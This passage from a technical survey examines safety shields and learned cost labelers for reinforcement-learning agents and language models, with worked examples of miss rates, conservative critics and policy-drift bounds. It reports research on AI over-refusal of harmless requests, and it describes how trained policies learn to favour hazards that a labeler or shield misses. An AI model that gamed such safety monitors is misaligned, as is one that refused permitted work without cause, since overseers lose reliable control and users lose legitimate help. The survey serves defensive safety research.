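Conformal calibration can guarantee a 5% miss rate with only 19 hazards because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. This is weaker than showing that a fixed system misses less than 5% of hazards. Even catching 30 out of 30 hazards would not prove that, because a system with a 5% miss rate would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. With 49 hazards and k = 1, there is an 8% chance that the threshold the developers actually get misses more than 5% of hazards. With 999 hazards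 and k = 20, that chance is practically zero. The miss rate is therefore known precisely only when the calibration set is large.

The bound also averages over kinds of hazard, so a labeler can satisfy it and still miss every case of a rare kind. Luo and colleagues build on a version of the method that divides the data into categories and calibrates each one separately. They use it to separate unsafe situations from safe ones. Developers could also divide the unsafe situations by kind of hazard, but only for kinds they know about and have examples of, so this would not reveal a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

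A poor model can meet the same bound, but it refuses more safe actions. A score unrelated to danger would need to flag about 98% of all actions to reach a 2% miss rate. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their tests, so useful scores exist for some tasks.

### How small rates add up

Even with a low miss rate, a shield is likely to miss at least one hazard if the agent meets enough of them. If the shield misses each hazard independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one miss in 50 hazards is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

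The conformal bound applies only to each hazard separately, and misses may not be independent. At a 2% miss rate, the expected number of misses among 50 hazards is one, whether or not misses are correlated. But if misses always occur together, there is a 2% chance that the filter misses all 50 hazards, and if they never occur together, it is certain to miss exactly one. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found that failures were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data.

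Sharing a threshold also makes the misses correlated. If the threshold is set at the most extreme of 49 calibration hazards, the filter misses at least one of 50 new hazards only if the most extreme of all 99 is a new one. The chance of that is 50/99, or 51%, compared with 64% if the misses were independent. The average is still one miss, because a badly placed threshold lets several hazards through.

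To keep the chance of any miss in 50 hazards below 5%, a developer could set the miss rate at 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration hazards. A limit on the average number of misses is easier to meet. If the limit is 5 per episode and the miss rate is 2%, the policy could propose 250 hazards per episode and still meet it. A shield with a known miss rate therefore suits a limit on average harm much better than a rule that something must never happen.

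### Shields for agents that misread their state

Two recent shields combine the game-like analysis of actions with measured errors in perception. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start from a shield for an agent that always knows its state. This shield permits an action if, with the best choices afterwards, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps is at most λ (here a threshold, not the multiplier). They calibrate the vision model to output a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The combined shield permits an action only if the original shield permits it in every state in the set.

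They distinguish local from global safety guarantees. An action is locally safe if, after it, a policy with perfect perception could very probably still keep the agent safe. Global safety limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state during a run. They prove that, for an agent with perfect perception that starts safe and always has a permitted action, this chance is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵀ over T steps. At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, the bound after 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no protection. Lowering it to 5% would require a λ of about 0.0017.

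Scarbro and colleagues prove neither guarantee when perception is imperfect. The local guarantee would follow if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded agent sees, but the first calibration set comes from an unshielded agent acting at random. They suggest running the shielded agent in simulation, recalibrating on what it sees and repeating, but they leave this for future work.

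In their test, a small simulated robot stands in for an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The vision model sorts camera images into 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings. Requiring higher confidence made the predicted sets of states larger and reduced failures, but left the robot stuck more often, meaning that no action was safe in every predicted state. For example, if the set includes positions near both edges of the taxiway, steering away from one edge would be dangerous if the robot were near the other. A real aircraft could stop or alert a person, so being stuck is usually better than failing, but it still ends the task.

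Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to count how often a vision model gives each output in each true state, and they put a confidence interval around each frequency. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only signals that depend on the state, which here are the vision model's outputs. While the agent runs, a shield tracks every set of state probabilities that fits those intervals and the history so far. It permits an action only if, under every such set, the action is safe with probability at least β.

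In their two-state example, the probability of state 1 is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. The vision model then gives an output that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6.

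This shield's global guarantee is that, with high probability over the labelled data, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the chance that a permitted action keeps the agent in the safe region. In the taxiing task γ is 1, so at β = 0.95 the guarantee for 20 steps is 36%. The agent avoided failure in 66% of runs. To guarantee 95% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.997.

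The table shows how often runs failed, got stuck or finished safely. Each row gives the setting with the fewest failures in 200 runs. "Single estimate" means a simpler version that tracks one set of state probabilities instead of a range.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, simulated camera | conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Taxiing, simulated camera | interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |
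| Taxiing, earlier vision data | interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing, earlier vision data | single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Avoiding obstacles | interval | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Avoiding obstacles | single estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |

The conformal shield had the fewest failures on the simulated camera data, but mainly because it blocked most runs. At the setting with the most safe finishes, it safely finished 25% of runs, compared with 38% for the single estimate. Choosing the best setting from the same runs used to measure failures also makes the failure rates look somewhat better than they are. On the earlier vision data, for example, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs at β = 0.9 but in 34% at the stricter β = 0.95.

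Results were much better when perception was more informative. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where each perception output nearly identifies the state, 97% to 99% of runs finished safely with every shield that could run, at its best setting. The interval shield was too slow for that task, which has 82 states, and for another with 344. These experiments support using shields in small systems with good perception. With poor perception, the agent either still fails often or gets little done.

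### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Labelled hazards can't cover everything that might go wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that also steers a robot away from unfamiliar situations. UNISafe uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. These predictions can be badly wrong outside the training data. In one example, the training data didn't include any cars entering an obstacle, and when a simulated car drove into one, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

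UNISafe trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted situation as a failure, like a known hazard. It looks ahead for actions that avoid both, and overrides the robot's action if it would lead to either.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold here too, but it uses familiar situations instead of hazards because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar situations. It therefore bounds false alarms in familiar situations but does not bound misses. In a driving simulation where all the hazards were absent from the training data, the calibrated filter missed about 5% of unsafe states, while one with a threshold 0.3 higher missed 57%.

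In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling it. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 attempts failed. A filter that covered only the labelled hazards reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%, while successes rose from 58% to 72%. UNISafe overrode the robot about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the simpler filter. Seo and colleagues say that their statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the safety of the whole system, so it does not rule out a failure rate as high as 20%.

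### What a shield does to learning

When a shield blocks an action during training, the agent never experiences what the action would have led to. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle this when the shield corrects the agent's choices. The training algorithm can penalise the blocked action, though the final policy may still include unsafe actions. Or it can give the blocked action the reward that the safe replacement earned, in which case training doesn't discourage the unsafe choice. They conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

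Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield calculates the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocks risky turns. An "informed" shield also gives the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. They rewarded the agent for winning, which encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

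| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, permissive | 741 | 925 |

Once its shield was removed, the policy trained behind an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the policy trained without one. Penalties from the strict informed shield recovered 78 of those wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalties work less well than real collisions because they punish moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, which makes the danger harder to learn. They conclude that a shield used in training must stay on when the policy is deployed.

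With a shield, all four policies won about equally often, including the one trained without it. The shield's main benefit in training was therefore fewer collisions, not a better final policy. In an earlier test in the same paper, an agent with a shield won 96 of 100 games and an agent without one won 54. Because the first agent still had its shield while playing, the gap doesn't show what it had learned.

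*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. Its agents learned with a shield for 1,000 episodes, and then the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it less and less often. The agents still did well because the shield had helped them find a rare reward early. Gradual removal worked better and led to far fewer violations than training without a shield, but it did not prevent them all. These agents kept learning while the shield faded, whereas the Snake policies lost it after they had stopped learning, which may explain why the results differ. Scarbro and colleagues go further and say that developers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. The Snake results suggest this is risky unless the policy has also learned to be safe without the shield.

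A policy that relies on its shield also weakens the bound on harm. The expected number of misses is the miss rate times the number of hazards the policy proposes. If training behind a shield doubles the number of proposed hazards, the expected number of misses also doubles.

The problem is worse if one learned labeler supplies both the shield and the cost. Every action that reaches the environment has already passed the labeler, so the labelled cost is zero and the multiplier falls to zero. In the earlier example with three ways of doing a job, the shield would block the unsafe way that the labeler flags. The agent would learn to always use the unsafe way that the labeler misses, because it earns more than the safe way. The Snake experiments can't show this effect, because their shield used the exact positions of both snakes.

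### When the trained policy proposes different hazards

The main objection to this view is that training changes which hazards the policy proposes, so the new hazards no longer resemble those used for calibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every policy update violates exchangeability. In the three-job example, training raised the miss rate from 1% to 95%, which would raise the limit from two misses in 100 steps to 95.

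A small shift in the kinds of hazard raises the miss rate by a limited amount. If a tenth of the new hazards are of an unfamiliar kind and the rest are like the old ones, the miss rate is at most 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a theorem about how much protection such a shift can remove. It also suggests leaving out features that are likely to change. For example, a danger zone defined only by position stays the same when the robot's speed changes, but it also doesn't distinguish a slow approach from a fast one.

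Several papers try to restore the guarantee by allowing for the change in policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* widens the safety margin after each update by a constant times the largest change in the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance, since a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. This works if developers know how strongly a change in policy can affect the robot's path. That is realistic for a system with known equations but much less realistic for a language model. The allowance must also be large enough to block hazards that the labeler scores as clearly safe, and an allowance that large would block many safe actions too.

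In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe and cap how much more likely any action can become under a new one. They estimate the new policy's risk using data from the safe policy, reweighted by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Choosing the loosest cap that looks safe would favour risk estimates that happen to be too low, so their method also considers every stricter cap and adds a correction. The resulting guarantee holds for a finite amount of data.

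A cap also limits how often the new policy encounters hazards that nobody has labelled. If the safe policy enters a blind spot once in 10,000 actions and the cap is 10, the new policy can enter it at most once in 1,000. But the method sets the cap from observed violations, so if the labeler misses some, the cap will be too loose.

Scarbro and Mangal reply that a new policy visits different states but doesn't change how often the vision model misreads each one. Their shield uses a separate error rate for every state, so it doesn't matter which states the policy visits. Their intervals also allow for some change in the error rates themselves, such as sampling error in the labelled data, but not for a large change in lighting or cameras. They add that conformal methods can also be corrected for a change in policy, though their comparison with the conformal shield didn't test this.

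The reply depends on errors being random within each state. Each of the 15 taxiing states covers many exact positions and angles, and the vision model may fail at only some of them. A policy could learn to favour the ones where it fails, which would raise the error rate without changing the state. For a language model, it isn't clear what the states would be.

Retraining the shield as new data arrive is also possible, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this trades off safety against exploration, because the agent has to try actions outside the shield's limits to learn about them. Adjusting the threshold during use requires a supply of correct labels.

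The most direct answer is to test the policy and its shield together after training ends. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the filtered system from starting points drawn from its real conditions of use and counts the runs that end in failure. If none of 1,000 runs fails, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of future runs under the same conditions will be safe. Because the test measures failures of the whole system, it covers hazards that the policy has learned to propose, including those in a blind spot. The test requires a way to recognise failures without the labeler, and it must be repeated with new runs if the policy is trained further.

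## The view that the labeler should err towards false alarms

The basic argument for a labeler that flags too much is that a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. A miss lets harm through, and training can then make the missed behaviour more common. A false alarm usually only reduces the reward the policy earns, and policies tend to learn to avoid systematic false alarms, as Qwen did when its checker rejected every correct answer in English.

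The cost identity makes the argument more precise. If the labeler never misses, then

C(π) = Ĉ(π) − F(π) ≤ Ĉ(π),

so a policy that keeps its labelled cost within budget also keeps its true cost within budget. The inequality holds for every policy, including one that training has pushed far from the behaviour on which developers tested the labeler. A calibrated miss rate has no such protection against a change in policy.

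If a labeler reports probabilities, lowering its threshold for flagging danger makes it more cautious. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, provided the probabilities are accurate.

### Why whole-segment labels err on one side

In the ideal case, Chirra and colleagues get such a labeler by giving every step the label of its segment. Let G be the number of times that a pair of state and action appears in segments marked safe, and B the number of times it appears in segments marked unsafe. The classifier's estimate p that the pair is safe minimises

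−G log p − B log(1 − p).

The slope of this loss is zero at p = G / (G + B). The pair gets a cost of one if p is below one half, which means B is greater than G.

One unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so an unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment. Its G and p are therefore both zero, and the labeler always flags it. A safe pair can appear in both kinds of segment. If it appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones, p is 0.375 and the labeler wrongly flags it. All the labeler's errors are therefore false alarms, so M(π) is zero and the inequality above follows.

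In this ideal case, a threshold of one half is stricter than necessary. Unsafe pairs have a p of zero, so any threshold above zero would catch them, and a lower threshold would flag fewer safe pairs. The extra strictness is useful only as a margin for a classifier that doesn't fit the feedback perfectly.

Longer segments produce more false alarms. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. The probability that a safe step's k-step segment also contains an unsafe step is then 1 − 0.99^(k−1), which passes one half when k reaches 70. From that length on, a labeler with enough data would flag every safe step. For a similar reason, Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments in their driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe.

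Instead of copying a segment's label to each of its steps, they could have fitted the probability that the whole segment is safe, which is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe. But over hundreds of steps that product shrinks towards zero, and in their test the gradients either vanished or exploded.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The proof assumes perfect judgements, complete feedback and a classifier that fits that feedback exactly. A robot moving through a continuous space almost never returns to the same state, so most pairs have no feedback. The evaluator saw between about 650 and 7,900 trajectories per task, and a neural network classified the remaining pairs by similarity. An unsafe state that resembles many safe ones can then get a p above one half, which is a miss. Chirra and colleagues also found that the network was less accurate on trajectories unlike its training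 data.

The results with a budget of zero are consistent with the labeler missing some unsafe steps, but they don't prove that it did. On Point Circle, the trained robot was unsafe on 1.9% of steps, or about 9.5 steps per episode. The best run with the true cost was still unsafe on 0.4% of steps, so part of the 1.9% may come from a policy that hadn't met its budget even by the labeler's count.

A transfer test gives clearer evidence of caution. Chirra and colleagues froze the cost function learned with the small robot on the Circle task and used it to train a four-legged robot from scratch. This robot had an average return of 2.00 and was unsafe on 0.18% of steps, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when trained with the true cost. A labeler whose errors are mostly false alarms should produce lower return and fewer violations like this, although there were only three runs of each kind.

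A developer could recover some of the lost reward by raising the budget. On Car Circle, larger increases gave better returns. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than F(π), the policy's own false alarms, which nobody knows in advance.

False alarms can also be harder to correct than misses. When the labeler overestimates the cost of a region, the policy avoids it, so the evaluator never sees the behaviour there and can't correct the error. When the labeler underestimates the cost, the policy enters the region and the evaluator's feedback exposes the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop, together with forgetting, made their policies overly cautious when they kept only about two rounds of past feedback. The loop favours safety as long as an evaluator keeps supplying correct labels. Without new labels, neither kind of error gets corrected, and the policy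 avoids the false alarms but not the misses.

### Critics that overestimate on purpose

The prediction of future cost can also err towards caution. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a cost critic to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure. They added a term to the usual prediction-error loss that raises the critic's predictions for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's prediction against a threshold. If the prediction is too high, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest prediction.

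They prove that after each update, with high probability,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here χ is the allowed failure probability, ζ is sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The overestimate Δ has a minus sign, so it offsets the other errors. But the last term is 14 when γ = 0.99 and δ and ε_C are both 0.01. A bound above one doesn't constrain a probability, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

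In five simulated tasks, including a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. Stricter thresholds reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ at zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate fell below the threshold only after about 500 episodes. Some failures were unavoidable, because the agent learned about danger only from a signal that it had failed.

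That signal was always correct, so these results show how caution protects against a critic's prediction errors, but not that it protects against wrong labels. When the policy takes an action about as often as it occurs in the stored data, training raises and lowers the predicted cost by roughly the same amount, so the prediction settles near the labelled cost. If a labeler misses a hazard that the policy often produces, the critic will learn a cost close to zero for it.

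*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still uses deliberate overestimates of cost. Its agent follows the learned policy only while the cost so far, plus a pessimistic prediction of the cost to come, stays below the budget. Otherwise it switches to a cautious fallback policy. If the agent's models of the environment are well calibrated, then with high probability every training episode satisfies the constraint.

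*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses a worst-case estimate, which it describes as a heuristic, so that one low prediction is less likely to let a dangerous action through. In the earlier example, two actions each had a true cost of 1, and the lower of their two noisy predictions averaged 0.75. If each action's prediction is instead the highest of four independent ones, the lower of the two averages 1.38. Critics trained on the same wrong labels would share those errors, and taking the highest prediction would not remove them.

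### When everything looks unsafe

The three-job example shows how a labeler can be too cautious. Suppose a stricter labeler flags the third behaviour, the fast and unsafe one that the original labeler missed, but doesn't distinguish it from slow, safe work. It therefore flags all three behaviours.

If the agent must do every job, no policy is within budget. The penalty is the same for each behaviour, so it doesn't affect which one is best, however high the multiplier gets. The agent picks the behaviour that earns 10, which is unsafe, and the true cost is 1.0, the same as with the labeler that missed too much. If the agent can decline a job for no reward and no cost, the best policy declines 95% of jobs and does the other 5% unsafely. The true cost is then 0.05, as intended, but the average reward is 0.5, compared with 6.2 under correct labels.

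*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in conservative critics. A policy with continuous actions improves by following the slope of predicted reward and cost, so its updates depend on how predicted cost changes from one action to the next. If the critic raises its predictions for safe actions to nearly the level of dangerous ones, the slope between them almost disappears. Adding the same amount to every prediction does not change the slope.

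Bethell and colleagues describe two more problems in the full version of their paper. Inflated costs in safe regions can oppose the reward and stop the policy from improving there. When the multiplier is high, the critic may also mark almost every action as unsafe.

One paper compared the slopes of three critics' cost maps with the true slopes in CarGoal2, a simulated driving task with hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. The paper's own critic, which overestimates mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is high, had an error of 0.10.

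The effect on learning is less clear than those errors suggest. On CarGoal2 itself, the agent earned a reward of 8.65 at a cost of 5.28 with the conservative critic, and 7.54 at 5.65 with the ordinary one. The conservative critic led to higher reward on four of the six tasks. The best evidence that it stalls learning comes from FetchReach, where a robot arm must reach a target. The average reward there was −1.53 with the conservative critic, 1.98 with the ordinary one and 3.92 with the uncertainty-weighted one, but rewards varied widely, so even this evidence is weak. Inflating costs risks flattening the slopes, but these experiments don't show that this harm usually outweighs the benefits.

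### Language models that refuse harmless requests

A language model can nearly always decline a request, so false alarms lead to over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that contains an alarming verb.

The labeler itself can be the source of excessive caution. Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses, and it passed only 94. Human experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 safe, including 86 of the 94, so the false-alarm rate was at least 88%. Of the responses the cost model passed, 91.5% were safe, barely more than the 90.8% for Pandit and colleagues' rival model, which passed 786. The cost model's J was at most about 0.09. Training uses its score as well as its verdict, so the signal may have been better than its J indicates. The measurement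 also comes from the developers of a competing method.

Pandit and colleagues partly blame the rankings in the cost model's training data. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairwise rankings but only five safety labels. When both responses in a pair are safe, the ranking still raises the cost of the slightly worse one, sometimes enough for the model to classify it as unsafe.

Over-refusal can also arise when every training label is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that no longer refused requests, training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The training data also included either about 22,000 general harmless examples or 248 harmless examples made by removing the harmful part of those requests.

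| Test | Before training | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The mechanism resembles whole-segment labelling. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents contains harmless parts, such as "explain the steps" and the mention of a cabinet, and the model learns to refuse these along with the theft. After training with the general examples, the model refused 71% of requests from which Xue and colleagues had removed the harm, and 45% of versions reworded to be less similar to the originals.

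The matched examples removed most of the false alarms on mathematics, but the share of harmful SorryBench requests that the model answered rose almost sixfold. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they could have missed refusals that were worded differently.

Tool-using agents can also refuse more harmless tasks when they are changed to refuse more harmful ones. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) added an explicit safety check and a refusal option to two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90% for both models, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 0% to 24% for GPT-5 and 19% for GPT-4o. The 0% rates may partly reflect how the benchmark counts refusals, since GPT-5's harm score was already low without the check, at 0.11, compared with 0.06 with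 it.

They also trained smaller models with a language model judge that compared whole attempts at a task. Counting each refusal as a flag gives a J for each model, which helps to separate better judgement from a general tendency to refuse. After training, Qwen3-4B's refusals rose from 13% to 23% of harmless tasks and from 86% to 89% of harmful ones, so its J fell from 0.73 to 0.66. Phi-4 started out far more cautious. Its refusals fell from 43% to 19% of harmless tasks and from 94% to 88% of harmful ones, which raised its J from 0.51 to 0.69. Safety training therefore doesn't always increase over-refusal, and an overcautious model can improve by refusing less.

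*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that letting a model reason about a request before answering only partly reduces over-refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds rewards on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones: the model must conclude that the prompt is harmless, answer in line with that conclusion and give a useful answer. This directly penalises over-refusal, but only on the kinds of harmless prompt that developers think to include.

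### The overlap theorem

The number of false alarms a cautious labeler must raise depends on how well it can distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) count these false alarms in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, which studies shields for robots that act from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a latent, a short list of numbers, and the shield receives only the latent and the proposed action. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent, the shield must treat a given action the same way in both.

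Exact matches almost never occur in real data, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe case. Suppose a log of 110 actions falls into three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain unsafe actions, and 50 of the 100 safe actions are also in those cells, so the overlap is 50%. By the theorem, a shield that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to catch every unsafe action in the log.

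To miss no unsafe actions, the shield must refuse every cell that contains one. It then also refuses all the safe actions in those cells, which together make up the overlap. A shield that refuses exactly those cells therefore reaches the minimum.

The last few misses are also hard to remove without refusing many safe actions. Refusing only cell C catches 80% of the unsafe actions and refuses 20% of the safe ones. Catching the remaining two unsafe actions means refusing another 30 safe ones.

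The theorem covers only the logged data, and the overlap depends on the size of the cells. Cells small enough to hold one action each would have no overlap. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell. The overlap is therefore most useful for comparing encoders with cells of similar size, and it isn't a hard limit on a real shield. But no classifier can separate two cases with exactly the same latent and action.

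### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts false alarms in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block sits in a random place. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. When the shield refuses an action, the ball brakes.

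The first encoder came from a world model trained without safety labels. The second came from a world model trained the same way but also to predict safety labels. The third was a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each encoder had the same kind of classifier on top, and conformal calibration set the allowed miss rate at 2%.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
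|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

The planner reached as many goals with the separate-encoder shield as it did without a shield. The shield cut the share of episodes that ended against a wall from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended against the block from 11% to 1%. The other two shields allowed even fewer wall contacts, 1% and 0%, partly because they stopped the ball so often. With these shields, the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything in 61% and 68% of episodes with a reachable goal. The planner runs with the separate encoder used a slightly more cautious classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the logged data.

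The block hazards show why a labeler's caution shouldn't be judged by its average. All three shields met the 2% level, within sampling error, but the first two barely represented the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The shield on the first encoder refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. The shield on the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. A labeler can thus refuse far too many safe actions and still accept unsafe ones, because it lacks the information to refuse in the right scenes.

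Stricter levels widened the gap between the encoders.

| Allowed miss rate | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused, world model | 4% | 20% | 30% | 67% |
| Safe actions refused, separate safety encoder | 4% | 11% | 16% | 28% |
| Safe actions refused, exact positions | 5% | 16% | 26% | 60% |

The choice of encoder hardly matters when the shield is allowed to miss 20% of hazards, but when the limit is 0.2%, the shield built on the world model blocks two thirds of all safe actions. Lowering the threshold is therefore a poor substitute for an encoder that represents the danger. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the hazards used for calibration came from random actions rather than the planner's proposals.

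Missing information doesn't explain every false alarm. The classifier in the last row received the exact positions and speeds, including the block's position, yet it still refused more safe actions than the one on the separate encoder. It hadn't learned to use its information as effectively.

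## Does keeping the policy close to known behaviour limit the damage?

A stricter threshold couldn't fix the maze shields whose encoders barely represented the block. Developers can instead leave the labeler unchanged and restrict the policy. If the trained policy mostly repeats the behaviour that people tested the labeler on, the test results should still indicate fairly well how accurate the labeler is.

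### A bound from the test results

Let ρ₀ be the occupancy of the tested policy π₀, and ρ that of the trained policy π. Suppose the trained policy does nothing more than w times as often as the tested one, so that ρ(s, a) ≤ w · ρ₀(s, a) for every state and action. The missed cost M(π) adds up ρ over the unsafe actions that the labeler passes, which gives

M(π) ≤ w · M(π₀).

For example, suppose trusted labels show that 0.1% of the tested actions were unsafe and passed the labeler. With w = 50, such actions make up at most 5% of the trained policy's actions. The bound holds for both random and systematic errors.

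In the three-job example, missed unsafe jobs made up 0.5% of the untrained policy's work and 95% of the trained policy's. A cap of w = 10 would have limited them to 5%. The policy would still take flagged jobs up to its budget, so the true cost would be 0.10, which is twice the budget but far below the 1.0 reached without the cap.

The test has to be large, because w also multiplies any uncertainty in its result. If people check n actions and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the true share of misses is below about 3/n. To keep missed actions under 1% at w = 50, that share must be below 0.02%, so people would have to check about 15,000 actions and find no misses.

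Small changes can also compound into a large w. A policy that makes each action at most 1.1 times as likely can make a particular sequence of 50 actions 117 times as likely. Ratios also multiply when the reference moves between rounds, as in Safe RLHF, so a ratio of 5 in each of three rounds allows a ratio of 125 overall.

### Why a KL penalty controls the ratio only loosely

Developers of language models usually restrict the policy with a KL term, which penalises the average log ratio, not its largest value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that raising the probability of a rare output from q to α adds roughly α log(α / q) to the KL divergence. Raising a missed behaviour from 0.1% to 5% of outputs therefore adds about 0.20, and raising it from one in a million to 5% adds about 0.54. The second change has a w of 50,000 instead of 50, but adds less than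 three times as much to the KL divergence.

The penalty does work against outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a reward model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it just 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 from the reference model and raised average reward by about 0.02.

They also prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when a learned reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare. A policy can then reach any average reward at a KL close to zero without being more useful than the reference model. This can't happen when the reward is bounded, and a yes-or-no safety label is bounded because each miss removes a penalty of at most the multiplier λ.

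*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the ratio itself over the new policy's behaviour, minus one. It is about 2.4 for the first change above and 2,500 for the second. Limiting the divergence therefore directly limits missed behaviour. If the divergence is at most 1, missed behaviour that starts at 0.1% can't exceed about 3.3%.

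Their theorem concerns any proxy reward that has a correlation of r with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true reward is at least

(1 / r) · (improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

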